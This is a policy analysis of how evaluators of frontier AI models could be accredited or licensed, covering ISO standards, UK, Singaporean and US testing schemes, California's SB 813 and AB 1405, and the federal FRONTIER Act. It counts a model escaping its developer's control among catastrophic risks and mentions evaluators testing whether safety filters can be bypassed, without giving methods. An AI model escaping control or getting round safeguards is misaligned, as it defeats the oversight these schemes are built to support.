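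Reporting is the easiest requirement for a careful evaluator to meet. The report has to identify the method, the item tested and the dates, note any departure from the method, and state that the results apply only to that item. But a laboratory reports to its customer, which for a frontier evaluator is usually the developer, and must keep the customer's information confidential. METR's report to Anthropic could have met all these rules, and Anthropic could still have cut material from the published version. Accreditation would need an extra condition to prevent such cuts.

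UKAS could probably accredit this evaluator for its one narrow test after a development project, if it were somewhat lenient about validation and traceability. The certificate would mean that the evaluator runs its stated test carefully and reports the result fully to its client. Many people would be tempted to read it as proof that a model with a low score is safe.

### Standards for reviewing a safety report

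The laboratory standard fits evaluators who work mainly with documents and interviews badly. Other standards in the same family cover work closer to theirs.

| Standard | What the accredited body does | Everyday example | Closest work on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Tests or calibrates | A laboratory that tests drinking water | Tests of what a model can do |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspects something and judges whether it meets requirements | A lift inspector | Audits against a rule or a developer's own commitments |
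| ISO/IEC 17029 | Checks whether a claim is true or plausible | A firm that checks a company's reported carbon emissions | Reviews of a developer's safety report |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Examines people and certifies them | A body that certifies welders | Credentials for individual auditors |

ISO/IEC 17029 is the best fit for reviewing a safety report because such a report is a set of claims. The standard distinguishes verification of claims about the past from validation of claims about the future. A reviewer would verify a developer's statement that it ran certain tests and got certain scores, but would validate its statement that the risk will stay low after release, which means confirming only that the claim is plausible. The parties also agree beforehand which claim the reviewer will examine and how much assurance the review will give. Readers of METR's review of Anthropic's risk report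 would benefit from similar precision about claims and assurance.

ISO/IEC 17029 sets out a procedure, but the criteria come from a separate programme for each type of claim. People who check carbon emissions can rely on detailed accounting rules, but there are no agreed rules on how much evidence a developer needs before it may claim that the risk of catastrophe from its model is low. UKAS could accredit a reviewer for following the procedure well, but two accredited reviewers might still reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

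ISO/IEC 17020 is the better choice for checking whether a developer kept its published commitments, since those commitments can serve as the requirements. It also allows professional judgement, which is needed when commitments are vague. The 2012 edition classifies inspection bodies by independence, and the strictest type may have no part in designing, supplying or using what it inspects. An evaluator that also sold the developer tools for building or monitoring the model would have trouble qualifying as that type.

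ISO/IEC 17024 covers the certification of individuals, so it fits the British plan for a profession. In August 2026 UKAS extended the accreditation of PECB, a training and certification company, to certificates for people who implement or audit AI management systems. PECB (2026) called this the first such accreditation in the world. Its announcement mentions people "implementing and auditing AI systems", but both certificates concern ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, so someone could hold one without ever having tested a model.

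### Schemes that already accredit testers

The US government has its own laboratory accreditor, the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which dates from 1976 and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that also houses CAISI. NVLAP accredits laboratories to ISO/IEC 17025. Its work on encryption shows how a government can combine private testing with an official decision. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must buy products that meet a published standard, FIPS 140. About twenty accredited private laboratories test the products, and a government office reviews their reports before validating a product. That review has at times taken more than a year, which would be far too slow for a frontier model.

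Under the Help America Vote Act of 2002, NIST evaluates laboratories that test voting machines and recommends suitable ones to the Election Assistance Commission, which decides whether to accredit them. Two laboratories have done most of the testing in recent years. A demanding accreditation scheme in a small market can leave customers with very little choice, and the market for frontier evaluation is also small.

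The closest American parallel for document-based audits is FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use. A2LA, a private non-profit, accredits FedRAMP's roughly 40 outside assessors under ISO/IEC 17020, and they must also meet FedRAMP's own requirements. The cloud company chooses and pays its assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest that worries critics of frontier evaluation. But the assessor works through a set list of security controls, 323 of them at the programme's moderate level, which leaves it less room to be lenient than a frontier auditor, who has no list of comparable detail.

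Britain has long experience with penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission. Under the CHECK scheme, the National Cyber Security Centre approves companies to test the systems of government and other important public bodies. A company needs qualified team leaders, and its testers need security clearance. A similar clearance rule for frontier evaluators would address developers' fear of leaks, but research groups with many foreign staff would struggle to meet it.

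CREST, an international non-profit membership body, offers recognition without government involvement. It has accredited nearly 500 companies, according to a CREST announcement in *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation* (Journal of Cyber Policy). CREST says applicants submit their policies and procedures for assessment, sign a code of conduct and renew each year through a lighter check. It also examines individual testers. Its company assessment appears to rely more on documents than a UKAS assessment does, which makes it easier to expand but gives customers less information about how a company performs on the job.

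In July 2026, CREST opened an accreditation for companies that use AI in penetration testing, and more than 50 members had already begun the process, according to Simpson (2026), writing for CREST. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reported that ten firms had it by September. A companion accreditation for testing the security of AI systems followed in August, according to Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing*. It covers whether attackers can break an AI system, but no CREST accreditation announced so far covers the imaginary cyber evaluator's work of testing whether an AI system can carry out attacks.

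Singapore has gone furthest towards accrediting AI testers specifically. Its AI Tester Accreditation Programme opened on 14 October 2026, five months after the government announced it. The programme is run by the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the country's infocomm and media regulator, rather than by the national accreditation body. Applicants must demonstrate the specific testing services they claim to offer against guidelines such as the regulator's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The foundation also looks at their finances, track record and capacity, and requires them to commit to doing business in Singapore. It charges no fees, and accreditation lasts 12 months, according to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*.

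The short term makes sense because methods change quickly. The foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that an assessment does not cover later changes to the system. According to Lianhe Zaobao, a Chinese-language daily in Singapore, the regulator's chief executive said at the launch that accreditation recognises particular proven abilities and does not mean that a firm can do every kind of test.

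Singapore could move this quickly because it wrote its own criteria and set a narrower task. UKAS works to international standards, which take longer to write but give its accreditations recognition abroad. Singapore's programme accredits firms that test applications, such as a company's customer service chatbot. Its guidelines were not written for deciding whether a new frontier model could help someone attack a power grid. The first five accredited firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan, none of which is among the four outside assessors that OpenAI named a month later.

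## California: state designation and a public register of auditors

In California, a state agency will decide which AI evaluators to recognise, rather than an accreditation body such as UKAS. Two laws of 9 September 2026 assign this task to the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology. Under Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), the agency will set criteria for designating expert evaluators as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), anyone who audits AI for compliance with state law will have to join a public register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an evaluator. Both cover AI in general and set no threshold for frontier models.

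### Regulatory markets

SB 813 started as an attempt to apply a theory called regulatory markets. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first set out the theory for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their longer law journal article, *Regulatory Markets* (2026), starts from two weaknesses in how governments regulate AI. Legislators and officials struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements, so governments rely on industry standards bodies, which have the skill but do not answer to voters. A 2023 preprint of the article gives the example of ISO/IEC 24027, the bias standard cited in the UK's roadmap. In the rest of the economy, regulators, judges and juries decide what counts as discrimination.

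Hadfield and Clark would divide the work between government and private regulators. The government would decide what outcome it wants, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars, and private regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving it. The government would license these regulators and audit whether they achieve the outcome. Companies that build or use AI would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they could choose which one. For large AI models, this would move some of the safety training and red teaming that developers now do themselves to independent firms.

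Regulatory markets depend on the government being able to measure outcomes. If it cannot tell which private regulators are doing well, companies will tend to choose the cheapest or most lenient. The government can measure car accident rates, but it cannot measure how well a private regulator prevents an AI catastrophe that has never happened. For the most serious risks from frontier models, it would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which is the same problem UKAS would face with a cyber evaluator. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every circumstance.

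The non-profit Fathom turned the theory into a bill, SB 813. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea from Hadfield to Fathom through the policy writer Dean Ball, who favours a similar arrangement he calls private governance. LawAI itself would rather make developers buy liability insurance. In Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman presented the bill as their proposal for a market in AI regulation.

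Freedman reports in *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations* that 65% of voters in Fathom's polls said they would trust a coalition of AI companies, scholars and policy experts to develop guardrails for AI, compared with 50% for the companies alone and 45% for the federal government. The results show some support for private governance in general, but respondents were not judging a particular scheme. Fathom also decided to build on tort law, under which people sue over injuries and damage. Every state has tort law, so a standard of care set in one state could influence the others.

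Hadfield and Clark would compel companies to buy regulatory services. Fathom's plan would instead let developers choose whether to seek certification and give those that earned it more protection in court. That protection had to be strong enough to attract developers, and it became the most controversial part of the bill.

### The 2025 bill: protection in court

Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, introduced SB 813 in February 2025. The bill was sponsored by Fathom, an outside group. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis written for an April hearing, describes the early version. Under that version, the state's Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Each applicant would submit a plan explaining how it would audit developers, how it would address risks such as cyberattacks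 and biological weapons, and how large a model update would require a new certificate. The Attorney General would assess the plan, the staff and the applicant's independence from the AI industry, but could not modify the plan.

If a certified system injured someone, the developer would have an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the injured person proves negligence. The defence would fail only for intentional misconduct. The committee's analysts gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable.

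The analysts also expected certifiers to lower their standards to win clients. The Attorney General could revoke a designation, but would depend largely on the certifiers' own annual reports and on audits in which they assessed their own independence. Hadfield and Clark's theory relies on close government auditing to keep standards from falling, and the bill provided little of it. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify. Because it hoped to be licensed under the bill, it was not a neutral judge of how strict the licensing should be.

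McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. The committee approved the amended bill by 10 votes to 0. The Senate Appropriations Committee warned in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) of unknown but potentially significant costs for the Department of Justice. The bill was still in that committee on 23 May, according to Plural Policy (2025).

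### The 2026 bill: a commission and two tiers of standards

In January 2026 McNerney gave the Attorney General's role to a new commission, renamed the private bodies IVOs and removed the presumption that would have helped certified developers in court. IVOs would still have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. The Senate passed this version by 31 votes to 7 on 27 January, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026). TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, complained that the framework lacked clear incentives, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The complaint was fair, because without the presumption developers would have had little reason to pay for a certificate.

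By June the bill had changed again. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a seven-member commission that would write minimum compliance standards, to establish whether an AI system met state law, and advanced safety standards, to identify systems that went substantially further. IVOs would apply the advanced standards, so the committee called IVOs "effectively super-auditors". This version came closest to Hadfield and Clark's idea that government should decide what private evaluators check for. The committee also added a provision, which survived, that an audit would be relevant in a lawsuit over harm but would not settle it.

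The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could have enough expertise to oversee standards for every use of AI. Before the final votes, the Legislature removed the commission and both tiers and gave a smaller set of tasks to the Government Operations Agency. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that the agency would no longer develop standards, only criteria for choosing evaluators. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37 to 0 on 30 August.

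| Version | Who would choose evaluators | What the chosen evaluators would do | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Certify developers, models and applications | Defence to claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Certify models and applications | Presumption that the developer took due care |
| January 2026 | A new commission | Certify models and applications | None |
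| July 2026 | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | Check systems against advanced safety standards | An audit to a published standard is relevant evidence |
| The law | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks, using methods they propose | An audit to an identified standard is relevant evidence |

Some descriptions of SB 813 are out of date. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the full statute, but the site's summary, marked as verified a week after the signing, still describes the commission.

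### What SB 813 requires

The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish requirements for applications, criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider existing standards from governments, standards bodies, auditors, AI companies and independent experts. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the Legislature. The agency must review the criteria regularly and, where practicable, accept reports that evaluators have prepared for similar rules elsewhere.

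The law sets no date for designating the first IVO and never expressly orders the agency to designate any. The 2025 bill would have required the Attorney General to designate at least one organisation, and critics feared this might mean designating an unqualified one. Designations under that bill would have expired after three years. The law gives no term but leaves the agency free to set one, and a cautious agency might choose one as short as Singapore's 12 months.

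An applicant must file:

- its qualifications;
- information showing how it meets the agency's criteria;
- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use;
- any documents the agency needs to check the application.

Applicants propose their own methods, which is the main feature the law keeps from the idea of regulatory markets. This should suit evaluators of frontier models, whose methods change quickly, but it also means two IVOs could use very different tests for the same risk. The agency will need people who can tell good methods from bad ones, and the law does not specify where it will find them.

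The agency must consider at least four criteria. The applicant should be able to assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods it uses. It should have staff, or outside experts, with enough technical skill. It should identify and manage conflicts of interest. Its operations and management should be independent of the company it assesses, and no outside party should control its conclusions.

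Under the conflict-of-interest criterion, an IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the developer it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. This prevents the most direct form of corruption, though the agency's own conflict-of-interest criteria would have to address an evaluator's wish to be hired again.

The independence criterion could be a problem even for an evaluator that takes no fees, such as METR, because it still relies on developers for access. The agency could reasonably treat that reliance as cooperation rather than operational dependence, which the statute does not define. The criteria also refer to AI systems "in operation". That probably includes a model a company already uses internally, but it is less clear that it includes a model still in training. This matters because evaluators now do some of their most valuable work before release.

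In drawing up its procedures for suspending or ending a designation, the agency must consider six kinds of problem:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misstatements in an application, audit report or required disclosure;
- conflicts of interest that damage independence;
- inadequate records;
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

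The Legislature added cybersecurity after July, but the four minimum criteria for entry omit it. This is odd, because an IVO could hold secrets from its first day. It would be strange if the agency did not use its authority to add a security requirement.

Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises its standards and methods and describes changes to its application, and to any governance policies or funding that bear on its independence. The IVO may redact trade secrets and material that could harm security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An IVO need not disclose which models it assessed or what it found, so its reports may contain no information about the safety of a particular model.

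SB 813 also does not require companies to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing or releasing AI in California. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The wording does not require an IVO to have done the audit, so a developer could apparently get the same benefit by using an undesignated auditor who followed the same standard. The benefit is small because courts could already consider whether a company followed a meaningful safety standard, as the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, pointed out in 2025.

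An IVO therefore gains official recognition but no exclusive work, and it brings its clients no special protection. Recognition may help it win cautious customers, such as a bank choosing between two unfamiliar evaluators. Freedman, by then Fathom's chief executive, said that the law would give companies "a credible way to show their system safeguards work as intended", according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Whether it does will depend mostly on how demanding the agency's criteria are.

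### What AB 1405 requires

AB 1405 sets less demanding standards for auditors' skill but much stricter limits on who may work. From 1 January 2029, only those on the agency's register may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The law calls the scheme registration, but it works as a licence for these audits, like the Gas Safe Register.

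The bill was originally narrower. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an enrolment scheme for auditors doing work that a state statute required an independent auditor to do. The scheme was due to start in January 2027, but the committee noted that no such requirement existed yet, so there would have been no audits to cover at the start. The Senate appropriations committee held the bill in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, and its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, revived it in 2026 alongside SB 813. The final definition also covers audits that a company commissions voluntarily to check its compliance.

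To register, an auditor gives the agency its name and contact details, the Californian laws it audits against, any certificates or accreditations it holds, and a description of up to 500 words. It also submits its standard operating procedure, including the standards it uses and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The agency does not require an exam, and it publishes the submitted information next to a statement that the state does not endorse the auditor. The auditor must report material changes within 90 days and display its registration number in its advertising.

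The published procedures could be the most useful part of the scheme. An auditor that doesn't claim its tests are valid will look weak beside one that explains how it checked them, and other specialists will be able to point out bad reasoning. The procedures will only be useful if auditors don't redact too much, since the law allows reasonable redactions to protect trade secrets.

The conduct rules require auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Each audit report must give the scope, the results and the evidence for them, suggest fixes for any deficiencies where appropriate, and state whether the company followed its own safety standards within the audit's scope. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's access to systems or evidence. Auditors must keep their records for at least ten years.

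The requirement to report gaps in access addresses one of the main weaknesses of current practice. If a developer withheld important documents, a registered auditor would have to say so in its report. But the report goes to the developer, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. A developer could receive a report that lists many gaps and tell the public only that an independent auditor had reviewed its controls.

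The conflict-of-interest rules bar an audit if the auditor has a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as such a relationship. Auditors may not assess their own work, such as a safety process they designed for the client. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit.

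The final law restricts later employment less than the 2025 text, which would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. An individual now may not seek or accept such a job while working on the audit, but may do so the day after it ends. An auditor could therefore try to please a future employer without discussing a job. The frontier field is small, and staff often move between developers and evaluators, so a one-year ban would have been a burden on individuals. The ban would still have been the better protection, because no rule requires disclosure of such moves.

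Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register, but they can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. Two auditors who make the same mistake may therefore face different disciplinary bodies, depending on whether they are accountants.

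Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not prevent their employees from doing so or retaliate against them. The agency may then investigate and obtain the information it needs. It can remove an auditor from the register for a violation and refer the auditor to the Attorney General, but only after giving written notice and a reasonable chance to fix or contest the problem. The agency does not routinely inspect auditors as UKAS does, so it would normally learn of bad work only if somebody complained. The auditor and the client who benefited know most about a lenient audit, and they have little reason to report it.

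The law provides no specific penalty for working without registration. Removal and referral apply to registered auditors, so the state would have to rely on general laws against unlawful business practices to stop an unregistered one.

Registration fees could become an obstacle for small groups. The agency estimated in 2025 that the earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The law limits fees to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees had to raise $5 million from 100 auditors, each would pay $50,000 a year, which would burden a ten-person research group far more than a large accounting firm. The Legislature could lower the fees by paying part of the cost from general taxation.

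### One evaluator under both laws

A small non-profit in Oakland might both test whether new models can break into computer networks and review whether developers follow their published safety frameworks. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks and comply with them.

In 2027 the non-profit can carry on as before. It may want to join the agency's working groups, since they help shape criteria that will later apply to it. Once the agency has published its criteria and opened applications, the non-profit submits its staff's qualifications and a description of its hacking tests. The agency asks how the tests were validated, and the non-profit can answer only in part, as would any cyber evaluator. The agency also asks about a developer that gives the non-profit free access to its models, and the non-profit shows a contract that gives the developer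 no say in the non-profit's conclusions.

If the agency designates the non-profit, it can call itself an IVO and must submit annual reports. Designation does not otherwise affect its hacking tests. A rival without the designation may run the same tests, and a developer may hire either organization but does not have to hire one.

In 2029 the two kinds of work come under different rules. Testing whether a model can hack is probably not a covered audit, because it measures the model's abilities and not the developer's compliance. Reviewing whether a developer follows the framework that SB 53 requires almost certainly is one, so the non-profit must register and pay the fee before doing such a review, even though it is already an IVO. Under SB 813, an IVO need not do compliance audits to register, but the bill also defines an IVO as a kind of auditor that conducts them. The agency will have to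 reconcile these provisions if groups that only test models want to apply.

It is unclear whether evaluators who test safeguards must register. If a developer's framework commits it to filters that stop the model from helping hackers, a team that tries to bypass those filters is arguably checking a control the developer needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that wrongly decides it need not register could be working illegally, so a cautious one will register whatever work it does. The agency can adopt regulations under AB 1405 and could use them to settle the question before 2029.

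Suppose the developer hires the non-profit to review its framework. One of the non-profit's best engineers cannot take part because she left the developer eight months ago, after building the safeguards under review there. The developer refuses to show the team some incident records. The non-profit has to describe that gap in its report, but the report goes to the developer, and the contract lets the developer remove confidential material from anything the non-profit publishes. Neither law forbids such a contract, although a strict reading of SB 813's independence criterion might if the cuts changed the conclusions that readers saw.

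A former employee later complains that the non-profit reported checks it had not made. The agency investigates, gives the non-profit a chance to respond, and then removes it from the register. The non-profit can no longer review compliance, but it can still test models for hacking ability. Removal does not automatically end its designation as an IVO. The agency would have to end the designation separately, although its procedures for IVOs must cover false statements in audit reports.

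### Similar bills

TechNet argued that California was adding to a patchwork of state rules and, according to the Assembly committee, cited an IVO proposal in Ohio (HB 628) and a pilot programme in Connecticut (SB 5). If each state designated evaluators by its own criteria, a small evaluator might have to apply several times for the same work. California's instruction to align with existing standards and accept equivalent reports would reduce this duplication, but only if other states did the same.

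Two California bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, would require operators of companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed to act as friends or partners, to undergo an independent audit every year. The Attorney General would set professional standards for the auditors and could pass certain information from the audits to other government agencies and public prosecutors. SB 813 and AB 1405, by contrast, recognise auditors without guaranteeing them work. If the chatbot bills became law alongside SB 813 and AB 1405, California could have two offices setting standards for AI auditors.

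These accounts date from 1 July 2026, when both chatbot bills were still pending in the Legislature. California's two-year session has since ended, so each bill has either become law or failed. The status of the Ohio and Connecticut measures may also have changed.

### Since the signing

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Government Operations Agency had convened the working groups or drafted any criteria. That is unsurprising before the law takes effect, but the agency will then have only a year to consult, write the criteria and publish them. SB 813 provides no money for this work and, unlike the January 2026 version, does not let the agency charge applicants.

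More rules may follow. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step in building infrastructure for future audit requirements, and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Californian legislators had tried several times to require independent audits, and an early version of SB 53 would have made large frontier developers hire an auditor every year. Each time, legislators removed the requirement, the bill stalled or, in one case, the governor vetoed it. Business groups had objected that there were no recognised standards for auditors or their conduct.

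The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. SB 813 and AB 1405 supply part of that framework, so a new audit bill could require developers to use a registered auditor or an IVO. The bill would still have to specify what the auditor checks for, because the Legislature removed the two tiers of standards that would have done so.

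## The United States Congress: federal licences for verification organisations

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and require the largest AI developers to hire one. California will also recognise IVOs, but will not require any developer to hire one. The bill goes much further than two earlier federal proposals, which would have produced only advice. It had not become law by December 2026, and one of its two lead sponsors was rewriting it.

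### Advice before licences

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on information policy, published its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* in March 2024. NTIA recommended that federal agencies work with interested parties on guidelines for AI audits and auditors, and that the government require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems where needed. The report was not binding and did not choose a body to recognise auditors. The Biden administration left office ten months later, and the recommendation on auditors never became a federal requirement.

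The VET AI Act (Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy AI) came closer to proposing credentials. Senators John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, introduced it in July 2024. Under the bill, NIST, the federal standards agency, would have written voluntary guidelines for assurance by developers' own staff and by outsiders. An advisory committee would then have recommended criteria for certifying the people and organisations that provide it, and NIST would have studied the market's capabilities and the demand for its services. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The senators reintroduced it later that year, but it has not become law.

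Like the UK's roadmap, the VET AI Act put guidelines before credentials. The FRONTIER Act would give the government 180 days to write the licensing rules, whether or not anyone had agreed on standards by then.

### Who would have to hire a verifier

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

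The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It sorts these developers by their total revenue and total spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
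|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside compliance auditor every year; file a disclosure statement |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed IVO for ongoing assessment |

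A developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. Revenue from any source counts, so only the spending test matters for a company with a large advertising or cloud business.

Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires officials reviewing them to consider advances in the efficiency of chips and algorithms, but such advances let a company build a dangerous model for less money, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. A developer that matched the leaders on a budget of $900 million would never need an outside auditor under this bill, let alone a licensed one.

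### Compliance and adequacy

The bill creates two kinds of outside reviewer but requires a licence for only one. The other, the annual compliance auditor, reports whether a large developer has "substantially complied" with its own safety framework, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. No official checks this beforehand, so in practice the developer decides who is competent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

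An independent verification organisation (IVO) must judge whether a very large developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon in a way that public sources could not, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

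Suppose a developer's framework requires extra filters on any model that scores above 40% on a test of laboratory skills useful for making a virus. A compliance auditor checks that the developer ran the test and added the filters if required. An IVO also has to judge whether 40% is the right threshold, whether the test measures anything a real attacker would need, and whether the filters work. A developer with a weak framework could pass every compliance audit, which is why the sponsors wanted a second reviewer for the biggest companies.

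The definition of adequacy also requires arithmetic that nobody can yet do reliably, and two competent IVOs could reach very different results from the same evidence. One might estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a model helps someone kill 10,000 people. That is one expected death a year, or about $13 million at roughly the value US agencies put on preventing a death, and the benefits of a popular model would easily exceed it. Another might estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year, or about $13 billion, and the model might fail.

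A team of hackers or biologists also has no special skill in estimating a model's economic benefits. And because the test compares total benefits with total risk, a literal reading would let a very useful model pass even if its developer had skipped a cheap safeguard. A test of whether the developer had taken every reasonable precaution would avoid this problem and be closer to what engineers already know how to judge.

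### Getting a licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official, and the bill sets no qualifications or fixed term for the post. The bill gives no role to CAISI, the department's existing team of model testers.

Each applicant would submit a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it would use;
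- how it would prescribe fixes and check that the developer had made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date;
- any subcontractors it would use;
- the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. Expert panels on particular risks would advise on these decisions. As in California, applicants would propose their own methods, but the federal rules would also have to include minimum requirements for assessments.

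"Independence from the artificial intelligence industry" is broader than independence from the client. A consultancy that earns large sums by installing AI products might fail the test even if it had never worked for the developer under review. The regulations would have to require IVOs to report their funding sources and revenue, and to audit their own staff and leadership for independence. The bill leaves almost everything else about conflicts of interest to those regulations. It expressly bars compliance auditors' fees from depending on their findings, but does not do the same for IVOs. It also places no limit on IVO staff taking jobs with developers. The Under Secretary could add both rules and probably should.

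Few companies would be in the top tier, so an IVO might earn most of its income from one or two of them. A non-profit that takes no payment from developers would avoid this dependence, but it would need donors to fund continuous assessment of some of the world's largest companies. The bill neither charges applicants a fee nor provides money for licensing, so Commerce would have to pay the staff from its general budget.

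An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists but would remain fully responsible for the result. This is sensible because the field has many small expert groups. A large firm could hold the licence, handle the paperwork and security, and bring in a ten-person team for the cyber tests. The team would have to follow the same rules as the IVO on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

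### Keeping it and losing it

The bill sets no expiry date for the licence and no procedure for renewing it, so it is looser on this point than Singapore's programme or UKAS. The Under Secretary could set an expiry date by regulation. Without one, the government would have to notice a problem before it acted.

The bill is stricter about revocation. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if:

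- the IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work;
- a material change compromised its independence;
- models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation;
- new technology had made its methods obsolete;
- it had failed to meet its legal obligations.

An IVO could keep its licence after a model failed by showing that it had reported the relevant weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer had not carried out. This part of the bill is the closest to Hadfield and Clark's theory, because it judges private regulators by results. It also gives IVOs a reason to list every conceivable weakness in every report to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

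The rule on obsolete methods is unusual and well suited to frontier models, but its only remedy is revocation. An evaluator whose tests had fallen one generation behind would need time to update them, and the bill sets no grace period. It also does not specify how long a developer would have to find another IVO. The separate rules on "corrective action" could fill both gaps. If only two or three organisations held licences, an Under Secretary might be very reluctant to revoke one, as regulators of large accounting firms have been.

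### What verifiers could see, and who would read their reports

A very large developer would have to give its IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, and to any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. Any security rules it imposed would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential information. The IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access. These terms are much better than the ones evaluators negotiate today.

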